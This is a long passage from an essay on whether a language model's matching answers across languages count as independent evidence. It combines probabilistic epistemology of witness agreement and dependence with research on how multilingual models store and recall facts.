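Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* helps explain why this seems hard to believe. When we know nothing about some witnesses, we tend to assume they are as likely to be truth-tellers as liars. But with ten suspects, a witness who is right half the time is five times as accurate as someone guessing. Two such witnesses who agree are right 90% of the time, and three about 99%. To have no credibility at all, a witness would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Roche argues that coherentists need agreement to support a claim only when we don't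 know how reliable the sources are, not when we have this much reason to distrust them.

Agreement across languages supports an answer if the model does better than guessing, even if it is wrong most of the time. If the model does worse than guessing, perhaps because it has learned a popular myth, agreement counts against the answer. For example, if a question has ten possible answers and the model is right 5% of the time, an answer it gives independently in two languages is right only 2.4% of the time.

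Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, replies that the impossibility results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Suppose, for example, that each of two witnesses has a 10% chance of being a truth-teller and a 90% chance of being a liar who names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If both name Smith, the probability that he is guilty stays at 10%. Now suppose both also say what the culprit was carrying, and liars invent this from 100 equally likely objects. If both say Smith was carrying a birdcage, either both are truth-tellers (probability 0.01) or both are liars who happened to match on the name and the object (0.81 × 1/9 × 1/100, or 0.0009). The probability that Smith is guilty rises to about 92%.

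Neither report alone changes the probability that Smith is guilty, but each raises the probability of the whole story, that Smith did it and was carrying a birdcage, from 0.1% to 10%. The example therefore doesn't show that reports can become credible by agreeing when neither supports anything on its own. It does suggest that a user comparing long answers should look for matching details she didn't ask for. If the Finnish and Swahili answers both add that a man on horseback slashed the ribbon before the official opening, they are less likely to have matched by chance on the date.

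Poston replies differently, using ECHO, a model of reasoning by the philosopher Paul Thagard. ECHO scores claims by how well they explain one another. With one report from an unknown witness, the hypotheses that the witness is truthful and that the witness is misleading get equal scores. With several matching reports, truthfulness scores higher. ECHO may describe how people reason, but it doesn't calculate probabilities, so a user can't learn from it how often matching answers are true.

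Huemer has since withdrawn his objection to coherentism, though he still finds the theory implausible. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, an account of his 2011 paper of the same name, he explains that full independence was too strict a condition. Agreement can support a claim as long as

$$P(W_2 \mid W_1, A) > P(W_2 \mid W_1, \neg A),$$

where ¬A means that A is false. In words, once one witness has made the claim, the other must be more likely to repeat it if it is true than if it is false. For languages, this means that a matching Swahili answer supports the English one whenever a right English answer is more likely to recur in Swahili than a wrong one. The languages can share many errors and still meet this condition, though the support will be weaker than the formula for independent reports implies.

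### A true answer and a reliable source

Agreement across languages can be evidence that an answer is true or that the model giving it is reliable. A user who wants the date of the bridge needs only the answer to be true. Someone who cites the model's consistency as a sign that it is trustworthy also expects it to be right about other things.

The two can come apart. Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, use a model in which each witness is either fully reliable and always names the culprit, or fully unreliable and picks a suspect at random. Suppose each of two witnesses independently has a 10% chance of being reliable, and they name the same suspect:

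| | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Named suspect is guilty, before the reports | 50% | 10% |
| Named suspect is guilty, after both name him | 60% | 33% |
| A given witness is reliable, before the reports | 10% | 10% |
| A given witness is reliable, after both agree | 11% | 17% |

When witnesses agree on one of ten suspects, their agreement is more striking, and better evidence that they are reliable, than when they agree on one of two. But the suspect they name is less likely to be guilty, because his initial chance of guilt was so low. If each witness instead had a 5 in 9 chance of being reliable, the named suspect would be more likely to be guilty with ten suspects (95%) than with two (92%).

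Olsson and, separately, Bovens and Hartmann proved that such reversals are unavoidable. However we measure how well reports fit together, a set that fits better is not always more likely to be true, even if the sources are independent and equally reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that coherence can still be useful in other ways, such as a sign of reliability. Schubert and Olsson think this may justify our habit of believing stories that fit together.

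Their results include a case that resembles one model answering in many languages. In this case, either all the reports come from reliable sources or none do, as when one witness gives all of them. In the simplest version, Shogenji's measure equals the factor by which the reports multiply the odds that the source is reliable. With ten possible answers, two matching reports multiply the odds by 10 and three by 100. A source's chance of being reliable would rise from 10% to 53% after two matching reports and to 92% after three. People seem to reason similarly. Schubert and Olsson cite a 1999 study in which consistency within one witness's statements raised the witness's perceived credibility more than agreement between different witnesses did.

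The result depends on the strong assumptions that an unreliable source answers at random, chooses afresh each time and is no more likely to make one mistake than another. In an earlier paper, *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs* (2012), Schubert and Olsson accept that one part of this, the assumed chance that an unreliable witness makes a given claim, doesn't hold in general, but they consider it a useful idealisation. A police line-up can come close to it if an unreliable witness has no bias towards any of the suspects.

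A language model may behave differently. If an unreliable source repeated its earlier answer half the time, two matching reports would multiply the odds of reliability by 2 instead of 10. If it always repeated its answer, the odds would not change, so agreement would be no evidence of reliability. Huemer similarly argues that a single witness who makes the same statement twice gains no justification merely by repeating it.

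The link between coherence and reliability also doesn't hold for every set of reports. Suppose one witness says the culprit was Anna or Ben, another says Ben or Carl, and a third says Anna or Carl. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't. They should lower our trust in witnesses we considered very reliable, since at least one must be wrong, and raise our trust in witnesses we considered nearly worthless, since their statements overlap. Schubert proved that because of cases like this, no measure of coherence always tracks reliability when reports differ in content. Long answers in different languages often overlap only in part, so consistency is a clearer sign of reliability when the answers are short and identical.

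If a model's errors in different languages were independent, a user could estimate its reliability on obscure subjects from how often its answers agree, without knowing any of the right answers. A model with the same accuracy r in two languages would give matching answers on a share of questions equal to r² + (1 − r)²/m, where m is the number of possible wrong answers. With nine possible wrong answers, agreement on 80% of questions would mean an accuracy of about 89% in each language. Shared errors would make the estimate too high.

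### Ruling out rival explanations

Scientists also look for agreement between different methods, and not always because the methods are independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He first thought the movement might be peculiar to the large, cylindrical grains of the plant he was studying, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then considered whether the cause was a force found only in living things, but powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, moved in the same way. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that the movement came from within the liquid, as Einstein's theory of molecules implied.

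In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that these experiments were far from independent. Most were nearly identical, so seeing the movement in one made it more likely in the next, whatever the cause. They were persuasive because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. A new experiment can do this only if the favoured explanation predicts the same result again and a rival predicts a different one. Testing minerals met this condition because a vital force would not have moved them.

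Schupbach's reasoning about scientific experiments and models also applies to languages. An English question about the population of Georgia could be about the country or the American state. In German the country is *Georgien* and the state is *Georgia*, so asking in German removes the ambiguity. Asking in another language can also test whether an answer depended on an odd phrase in the question or on a false page that exists in only one language. If one of these problems caused a mistake, the model would probably not repeat it in the other language, but it would probably repeat a fact it had learned well.

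A model can still give the same wrong answer in every language. If journalists have translated a false story into 40 languages, the model may repeat it in all of them. A population figure that was right when training ended may be out of date in every language. If the model has stored a wrong date in a form that all its languages use, changing the language will not reveal the mistake. Testing whether an answer was a lucky or unlucky random draw doesn't require a second language, since asking again in English is enough.

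The choice of languages matters more than the number. Asking in Norwegian after asking in Danish probably adds little evidence, because the two languages have similar wording and their speakers often read the same sources. Asking in a language with a different grammar and a separate body of writing on the subject could rule out more of the other explanations for agreement.

Agreement across languages can stop adding support well short of certainty, unlike agreement between independent witnesses. Suppose that, after the English answer, there is a 50% chance that the model has learned the true fact, a 30% chance that the wording caused a mistake, and a 20% chance that the same error appears in nearly every language. A Swahili answer would match only 5% of the time if the wording was to blame, but almost certainly under the other two explanations. A match therefore raises the probability that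 the fact is true to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.015 + 0.2), or 70%. A match in a third language, again with a 5% chance if the wording was to blame, raises it to 71%. A hundred more would leave it there, because the answers would match whether the model had learned the true fact or the widespread error. The user would learn more by checking the original record.

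## The objection that one model in many languages is one witness

Someone who doubts a story in the morning paper can't check it by buying more copies. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used this example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) when discussing a person who can't remember when a train leaves and checks the time by picturing the timetable page. He objects that the picture can't confirm the time unless it can itself be tested, because "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

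Asking one model the same question in ten languages is like reading a newspaper that one newsroom publishes in ten languages. A reader who compares the editions can catch a misprint or a translation error, since either would probably affect only one edition. But if the reporter got a date wrong, all ten editions will carry the wrong date. A model's languages normally share the same parameters, so if training left a wrong date in those parameters, the model has no separate source for its Swahili answer. On this view, consistency across languages is only self-consistency with translation added, so it is not independent corroboration.

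The comparison is limited, partly because Wittgenstein's main example was a table that exists only in someone's imagination, whereas anyone can test a model's answers against published records. A person's memories of the same fact can also come from separate sources. A traveller who heard the departure time from a friend and once read it on a timetable has some reason to be more confident when the two memories match. A model that learned a date from Finnish pages and from unrelated Swahili ones may be in a similar position.

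### When another believer adds evidence

In his work on experts, Goldman considers when the number of people who hold a view adds to the evidence for it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as accurate as the guru, but a novice who has heard the guru's opinion gets no further evidence from theirs. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four accepted it uncritically.

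Let X stand for one person's belief in a claim H, and Y for another person's belief in it. Together they support H to the degree that both beliefs are more likely if H is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

The last fraction measures the evidence Y adds. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the fraction is 1/1 and the follower adds nothing. A follower who repeats 80% of the guru's beliefs, true and false alike, also adds nothing, because the fraction is 0.8/0.8. Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false, which is the condition Huemer later gave for witnesses.

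Goldman describes two ways to meet this condition. Y might reach the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or might hear X's reasons and look for faults in them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that we may assume experts are independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third person. One model's answers might also not be independent, because they share a source. If a user asks in separate conversations, the Swahili answer can't copy the English one, but both come from the same parameters.

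Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) describes a case in which millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that they never misapply. Nobody copies anybody else, and they may all have discovered the method separately. If they all judge a bird to be male, the chance that it is male is still 90%, because anyone who knew one verdict could have predicted the rest. If one person using a different but equally reliable method judges it to be female, the chance that it is male falls to 50%. By the same reasoning, if a model's answers in nine languages all draw on one stored date, together they may count for no more than its answer in a tenth language that draws on something else.

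### Followers who use their judgement

The philosopher David Coady rejects Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* (2006). In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain his reply with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat a forecaster's predictions may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If so, their agreement is evidence that this forecaster is worth following.

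Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and a forecaster predicts rain. The forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, who is right half the time. The prediction raises the chance of rain to 70%. A neighbour repeats 90% of a good forecaster's predictions and 30% of a bad one's. If she repeats this one, the chance rises to 80%. More neighbours like her could never raise it above 90%, because they can show only that the forecaster is good.

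This example meets Goldman's condition because the neighbour would repeat 69% of true predictions but only 40% of false ones. Someone who relies completely on another person's forecast can therefore still add evidence, but the example doesn't show that undiscriminating agreement adds any.

Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that a person who takes a belief entirely from someone else can still provide additional support by agreeing, if she assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already believes. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. Lackey accepts that a parrot's agreement adds nothing, but thinks this is because a parrot is not a rational believer.

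Barnett answers that rational believers can also add nothing, as the chicken experts show. He agrees with Lackey that checking matters, and explains why with the example of a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answers in a logic exam but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake. If Beth is right 80% of the time, the answers Chad leaves unchanged are right 89% of the time. If Chad looks over the answers but never changes one, the figure stays at 80%.

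A model answering in Swahili doesn't normally assess its English answer the way Chad assesses Beth's. But what it learned from Swahili pages could still provide some of the same check, by making a wrong date less probable in Swahili when those pages contradict it. Agreement between partly dependent answers can therefore be some evidence that they are right, and the dispute about languages is largely over how strong that evidence is.

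### How copying weakens agreement

The formula for independent reports needs only one more quantity to allow for dependence. Let r again be the probability that an answer is right, and m the number of equally likely wrong answers. With probability c, the second answer copies the first, and otherwise it is independent. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, use the same quantities to detect websites that copy from one another. The probability that two matching answers are right is

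$$\frac{c\,r + (1-c)\,r^2}{\big[c\,r + (1-c)\,r^2\big] + \big[c(1-r) + (1-c)(1-r)^2/m\big]}.$$

The term cr is the probability that the first answer is right and the second copies it, and (1 − c)r² is the probability that both are right independently. The other two terms give the probability of a shared error, which is c(1 − r) for copying a wrong answer and (1 − c)(1 − r)²/m for making the same mistake independently. With r at 0.6, m at 9 and c at 0.5, the four terms are 0.30, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.009, so copying accounts for about 96% of the shared errors.

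| Chance of copying (c) | Answers that match | Matching answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% |

Accuracy is 60% in every row. As copying increases, the answers match more often, but each match is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, until a match adds no evidence beyond the first answer.

For a language model, "copying" means any common cause that makes the two answers the same. The formula assumes that copying is equally likely for right and wrong answers, which may be false. If right answers carried over to the second language 80% of the time and wrong ones only 20%, matching answers would be right 85% of the time, even though copying would be slightly more common overall than in the middle row of the table.

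The formula also covers only two languages, and c doesn't determine what happens with more. Suppose c is 0.5 and ten languages agree. If each of the other nine separately has a 50% chance of copying the first on any question, the shared answer is right about 99% of the time. If all ten give the same stored answer on half the questions and work independently on the other half, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time, because ten independent answers would rarely all match and nearly every unanimous answer is therefore a stored one. Under this second pattern, three matching answers are slightly weaker evidence than two (67% against 70%).

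Accuracy also varies between languages, and some wrong answers are more likely than others. The numbers in the table therefore show how quickly dependence can weaken agreement as evidence, but they don't estimate how reliable any real model is.

### Why answers in different languages may depend on each other

The newspaper comparison focuses on the shared parameters. Diskind and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's answers in different languages are not fully dependent on one another. When models reasoned in the language of the question before answering, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points on general facts and by 6 on facts that had a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested. When they reasoned in English instead, it rose by 12 and 9 points. When they reasoned about where a fact came from and chose the language themselves, it rose by 16 and 15 points, with the same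 amount of computation as reasoning in the question's language.

If the answers in every language were copies of one another, changing the language should have made no difference. The researchers attribute the extra gain to the change of language. The largest gains may also be partly due to the instruction to think about the fact's origin, so the smaller gains from working through English are cleaner evidence.

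A developer could avoid shared parameters by training a separate model for each language. *Ask a Local* (2025) uses language-specialised models in roughly this way and treats divergence between them as a sign that a statement is invented. But the models' training texts can still depend on each other. If a Swahili page is a translation of an English one, a mistake on the English page can end up in both models. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy as examples of misinformation that spread across the web.

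Copied text can also mislead a majority vote. In an example from Dong and colleagues, five websites list the employers of five researchers. One site is right about all of them, but two others copy from a site with several errors. As a result, the most common answer is wrong for three of the five researchers.

A misconception common to many cultures can produce shared errors even without copying. Many people believe that heavier objects always fall faster, because they have seen stones fall faster than feathers. Finnish and Swahili writers could each make this mistake without reading the other's language. Even separate models, each trained only on text by writers of one language, could all learn the mistake. They would be like Barnett's chicken experts, who may have discovered the same fallible method separately.

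Such models would not be independent from the user's point of view, even though nothing passed between them. She doesn't know which questions attract a misconception, so finding out that the Finnish answer was wrong would give her reason to think that this question does and that the Swahili answer is probably wrong too. A few shared misconceptions can make matching answers much less reliable. Suppose two separate models have r at 0.6 and m at 9. If, on one question in ten, each instead has a 90% chance of repeating the same myth and otherwise answers correctly, the share of matching answers that are right falls from 95% to 77%.

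Even models from different companies share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This figure is not an estimate of c, because forecasting is different from recall and a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common.

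### Measuring dependence

Manev found that answers differed between languages in all four models he tested, so they were not perfect copies. But the rate of difference doesn't by itself measure independence, because differences can be noise. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die before each true-or-false question. He copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. They disagree on a sixth of the questions, yet Chad's agreement gives no further evidence to anyone who has seen Beth's answer, because the die roll has nothing to do with which answer is correct.

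The same problem affects comparisons with self-consistency. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports on a small model, Qwen-2.5 7B, that answered each maths problem 32 times in each language. Its answers matched more often within a language than across languages, even after training that increased both kinds of agreement. Answers in different languages may be less dependent on each other than repeated answers in the same language, or they may just contain more random mistakes.

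Shared errors are better evidence of dependence than shared right answers, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake when many are possible. If each source is right 60% of the time (r = 0.6) and each question has nine possible wrong answers (m = 9), Dong and colleagues' equations imply that one shared wrong answer multiplies the odds of heavy copying (c = 0.8) versus no copying by about 18. A shared right answer multiplies them by only about 1.5.

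Researchers can therefore take the questions that a model gets wrong in both languages and count how often the wrong answers match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses this measure to compare separate models. With the same values of r and m, the wrong answers would match 11% of the time if they were independent and 75% if c were 0.5. The measure requires questions with many possible answers. Ahmad and colleagues have models judge claims as true or false, so two wrong judgements always match. Such a test can show only whether a model misjudges the same claims in both languages more often than by chance.

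To judge how strongly a match supports an answer, researchers also need to know how often matching answers are wrong. They can estimate the last fraction in Goldman's equation by asking questions with known answers and counting how often the Swahili answer repeats a right English answer and how often it repeats a wrong one. If it repeats 80% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones, a match multiplies the odds that the English answer is right by about 1.5, which raises a 60% probability to 70%.

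These counts would not show why the errors are shared. To find out, researchers could ask the same questions of models trained separately on different languages. If those models shared wrong answers as often as one model does across its languages, copied texts or common misconceptions would be a more likely cause than shared parameters.

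## Whether a model's languages draw on the same stored facts

If a model stored a date once for all its languages, its Finnish and Swahili answers would both draw on the same entry, so a match between them would not be independent confirmation of the date. A match would be closer to independent confirmation if the model stored the date separately for each language. Researchers have studied which description fits better by examining models' internal calculations and comparing large numbers of answers.

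### How a model recalls a fact

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, a layer receives a long list of numbers, adjusts it and passes it on. The model then converts the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can apply the same conversion to a middle layer's list to see roughly which word the model would predict at that point.

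In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied how two small open models recall simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, by tracking how the right answer ranks among possible next words at each layer. One was LLaMA2-7B, a 32-layer model they tested in 12 languages. Its early layers don't favour the right answer in any language. From about layer 12, the right answer rises in the ranking both in the language of the question and in English, even if the question contains no English. After layer 28, the English word drops back while the word in the question's language keeps rising.

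The lists of numbers follow a similar course. When the researchers compared the same question in English and another language, the similarity of the two lists peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Because two questions about capitals might look alike whatever the country, the researchers also compared a question about Canada's capital in one language with one about Spain's capital in another, and with one about Spain's official language. In LLaMA2, questions about different kinds of fact separated at around layer 9, and questions about different countries from layer 12. The same question in two languages stayed close until layer 28.

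The model therefore seems to connect the words of the question to a representation that its languages largely share, find the answer there, and then put it into the question's language. The shared representation can lean towards one language. About 90% of LLaMA2's training text was English, and in the model's middle and upper layers the logit lens shows mostly English words, even for a Chinese question. In BLOOM-560M, whose training text was more balanced across languages, the logit lens shows a mixture of mainly European languages.

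### Where recall fails

A model's middle layers can favour the right answer before its last few layers switch to a wrong one. Wang and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers favoured "Ottawa", but it answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. On average across such questions, the wrong answer overtook the right one only in the last layers.

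To test whether the last layers cause such errors, the researchers bypassed them. For each language, they fitted a simple linear function that predicts the last layer's output from an earlier layer's. Replacing the last layers with this function raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Memorised answers can't explain the gain, because the researchers fitted the function to questions that the model already got right. But the replacement removed only about 16% of LLaMA2's errors. A better function might remove more, though many of the errors probably start in earlier layers.

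A different kind of test also points to the last layers. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced the name with its Arabic or Tamil equivalent. In the larger of two Llama 3 models, the predictions for the original and mixed sentences became more similar from the middle layers onwards, then hit a bottleneck at the last layer.

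Recall can also fail at the start when the model doesn't connect a name in one language with the same name in another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 open models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. For each fact and pair of languages, they had the model translate the subject (such as Canada) and the answer (such as Ottawa) in both directions. When all four translations failed, the model gave the right answer in both languages less than 10% of the time.

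However, matching the names is not enough for a model to recall a fact in both languages. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, got at least one of the four translations right in nearly every case but was right in both languages in only 64% of cases. More than 99% of the facts that the Gemma models recalled in both languages had passed this translation test. But the test is so easy for the 12B model that almost all the other facts passed too, so it explains few of that model's errors.

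Liu and colleagues then added to each question the English name of its subject, so that a Japanese question about France contained both the Japanese name and "France". This raised accuracy from 43% to 56% in OLMo 2 13B, a model trained mainly on English, but only from 73% to 76% in Gemma 3 12B.

These questions are mostly about well-known places and people. Obscure names cause more trouble, even in larger models. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses ECLeKTic, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Accuracy falls when the questions are in one of the other 11. Keeping the names in their original language removed 60–70% of this fall for Google's Gemini 2.0 models. Yet a model can sometimes recognise a name it has probably never seen in the language of the question. One question asks which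 part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, in India. The answers were right in almost every language, although the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

Mistakes at the start and end of this process are partly separate for each language. If a model fails to recognise a name in Japanese, it may still recognise it in Spanish, and a user who compares the two answers will probably find that they differ. But if a fact is wrong in the shared representation, the same mistake can appear in every language.

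### How languages come to share facts

A model can learn to answer a factual question in Arabic from Arabic text or from English text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied both routes in OLMo-7B, whose developers have released its training text and many intermediate versions. For each of 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the training documents that mention both halves of the fact, such as France and Paris, as spelled in that language. The model was more likely to recall facts that appeared in more documents, with a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of the count and the probability of recall.

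In Arabic, the model correctly recalled 209 of the 1,197 facts even though they appeared in fewer documents than the cut-off that best separated recalled facts from the rest. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English. In support, they found that the model's internal representations of these facts were closer to their English versions than was the case for rare facts it got wrong. Most of this transfer happened early in training for Arabic, Greek and Korean, but it continued for longer in Spanish and other languages that use the Latin alphabet.

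The count of 209 probably includes some lucky guesses, since most of the surprising successes involved questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on. The distinction between the two routes still matters when comparing answers. If a fact is common in both Arabic and English text, the two answers may reflect separate evidence. But if it is rare in Arabic, the Arabic answer may come entirely from English text, in which case its agreement with the English answer adds almost no evidence that either is correct.

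A model that learns the same fact in two languages might store it once or separately for each language. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* with knowledge editing, which alters a model's parameters to change its answer about a particular fact. If an edit made in English also changes the answer in Hebrew, the two languages share at least part of the fact's representation; if not, the model probably stores the fact separately for each.

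They found that high consistency does not necessarily mean shared storage, particularly between languages with different scripts. A model can therefore give the same answer in two languages by using a separate stored version of the fact for each. They also estimate that sharing facts fully across languages could raise a model's accuracy in its best language by up to 150% on average, so the model seems to store many facts that it can recall in other languages but not in its best one.

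This is compatible with the shared middle layers that Wang and colleagues found. Two sets of parameters can produce the same internal representation of Ottawa, just as two encyclopedias with different authors can use the same English word for it. Separate storage doesn't guarantee independent evidence, because the Hebrew text may be a translation of the English.

### Wider scatter around the same answer

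When a model is right in Hindi and wrong in Hebrew, it may favour a different answer in Hebrew, or it may favour the same answer less strongly. Piratla and colleagues at Google tried to distinguish these explanations. One of their questions is when Kreeda Bharti was established, a fact from a Hindi article. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gives the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi. Its guesses in Hebrew might fall anywhere in recorded history if it had no access to the fact in that language, but they should scatter around 1992 if it were only less confident.

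Their mathematical model treats answers with the same meaning as one answer, whatever the language. Each possible answer y has a score z<sub>y</sub>, and the probability of giving it in the source language is

$$P_s(y) = \frac{e^{\alpha_s z_y}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_s z_k}}.$$

The number α<sub>s</sub> controls how much the model's answers vary. When it is large, the model nearly always gives the answer with the highest score. In a target language, the model may use the same scores with a smaller number, α<sub>t</sub>, so its answers vary more but the highest-scoring answer stays the same. The researchers call this unbiased error. With biased error, the target language has different scores and a different highest-scoring answer. π is the share of questions where any error is unbiased.

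Repeated questioning can separate the two. Suppose there are three possible answers, which the model gives 80%, 10% and 10% of the time in Hindi. If α is half as large in Hebrew, the same scores produce those answers about 59%, 21% and 21% of the time. With biased error, the 59% might belong to one of the other answers instead. The Hindi and Hebrew answers would then match this often:

| In Hebrew, the model has | One answer in each language | Most common of ten in each |
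|---|---|---|
| The same favourite, with wider scatter | 51% | 87% |
| A different favourite | 24% | 6% |

Combining answers makes the languages agree more if they share the same most common answer, and less if they don't. Setting the temperature to zero to remove the scatter can change which answer the model favours. On the Kreeda Bharti question, Gemini's answers averaged 1991.7 at the default temperature, but at zero it always answered 1986.

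Piratla and colleagues therefore drew ten answers to each question in each language from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For ECLeKTic, they converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared the average for the source language with the average for all 11 target languages. On about 90% of questions, the two averages were as close as one would expect for correct answers worded differently. Using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, with some of the options translated into other languages, they estimated π at about 95%.

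These percentages cover all questions, including those the model got right, so they don't show that scatter causes 90% or 95% of the mistakes. On ECLeKTic, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 67.7% of the time in the source language and 58.9% in the target languages. The remaining 10% of questions could account for this whole gap of about 9 points if the model favoured a wrong answer to them only in the target languages. Averaging 11 languages can also hide one in which the model favours a different answer. The multiple-choice estimate also undercounts mismatches. If the model picks an option 60% of the time in the original and 40% in the mixed version, where another option now leads, the method counts only 0.2 of a mismatch.

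Accuracy itself converged, which is better evidence for the scatter explanation. On ECLeKTic questions whose answer is a year, the difference in accuracy between source and target languages was no longer statistically significant for three of four models once the researchers combined ten answers. Some of the remaining biased cases were translation errors. One Chinese question about the Rock Basement festival used a name that translated back as "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly when the researchers restored the original name.

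If most differences are scatter, agreement across languages largely measures the model's confidence. Piratla and colleagues define confidence as the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, and found that agreement between languages rose steadily with confidence in the source language. Someone who had already asked many times in Hindi would learn nothing more about the date by asking in Hebrew. Like the die that Chad rolls in Barnett's example, the extra scatter would make answers differ for reasons unrelated to the truth. Someone who had asked only once in Hindi would usually learn more by asking again in Hindi, where the model's preference is clearer. A match supports the answer only to the extent that the model is more likely to be right when it is confident.

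### A shared signal of doubt

There is some evidence that a model represents its confidence similarly in different languages. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two open models to predict whether the models' French answers were right, then applied it to other languages without further training.

On one set of questions, a classifier trained on French scored a randomly chosen right answer from Qwen3 8B higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in both French and Spanish, 80% in Russian and 64% in Japanese, where chance would give 50%. A classifier trained on Japanese reached 87% in Japanese, so the signal was present in that language but partly in a different form. On a second set of questions, the French classifier reached 72% in both Russian and Japanese. The useful information was concentrated in the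 middle layers, where other researchers have found shared representations of facts.

A model can have a common signal for uncertainty across languages and still be uncertain about different facts in different languages. The common signal may let a developer estimate confidence from a single answer, without asking the question again in other languages, but the scores would need correcting first. For Russian on the second set, they differed from actual accuracy by an average of 42 percentage points.

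### What thirteen languages add

If languages differed only in how much a model's answers vary between attempts, asking 13 times in the language of the question and taking a vote should recover much of what asking once in each of 13 languages does. Diskind and colleagues compared the two methods on ECLeKTic and on CLIKE, a set of general facts that Ifergan's team built from Wikidata and that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. The model reasoned before answering in every attempt. Another language model call then selected one of the answers, by majority vote on CLIKE and by weighing the answers on ECLeKTic.

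| Attempts | CLIKE: right answer selected | CLIKE: found at least once | ECLeKTic: right answer selected | ECLeKTic: found at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, in the question's language | 62.1% | – | 44.6% | – |
| Thirteen, in the question's language | 61.2% | 76.1% | 50.6% | 71.6% |
| One in each language | 72.3% | 86.3% | 54.0% | 79.3% |

On CLIKE, repeating the question in the same language didn't help, while changing the language added about 10 points, which scatter can't explain. The scatter explanation fits better on ECLeKTic, one of the datasets used to test it in the paper that proposed it. There, repetition alone produced roughly two-thirds of the gain. The two teams also set up their models differently. Diskind and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a model that reasons at length before answering may already recover some of these facts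 by itself.

The gain on CLIKE went mostly to languages in which the model had been weak. Voting across languages raised accuracy from 53.3% to 72.1% for questions in Japanese and from 54.4% to 73.3% for Hebrew, but only from 70.0% to 74.1% for English. With another way of combining the answers, labeled "naive", the English figures were 72.1% and 73.1%, a difference small enough to be noise. The gain in Japanese probably came in large part from English.

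Piratla and colleagues tried a method that needs only one prompt, containing the question and five translations of it. With this prompt, the share of ECLeKTic questions that GPT-5 got right in both the source and target languages rose from 50.9% to 54.8%. The researchers take this as support for the scatter explanation, but the translations might also help by giving the model names it recognises more easily. Between Hebrew and Indonesian, GPT-5's score fell from 46.6% to 31.0%, which neither explanation accounts for.

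In the 13-language experiment, the model often produced the right answer but didn't select it. On ECLeKTic, it answered 79.3% of questions correctly in at least one language, but its final answer was right for only 54.0%. The 79.3% figure is generous, since a lucky guess in any language counts as a success. Still, a majority vote will miss a fact that the model can recall in only a few languages.

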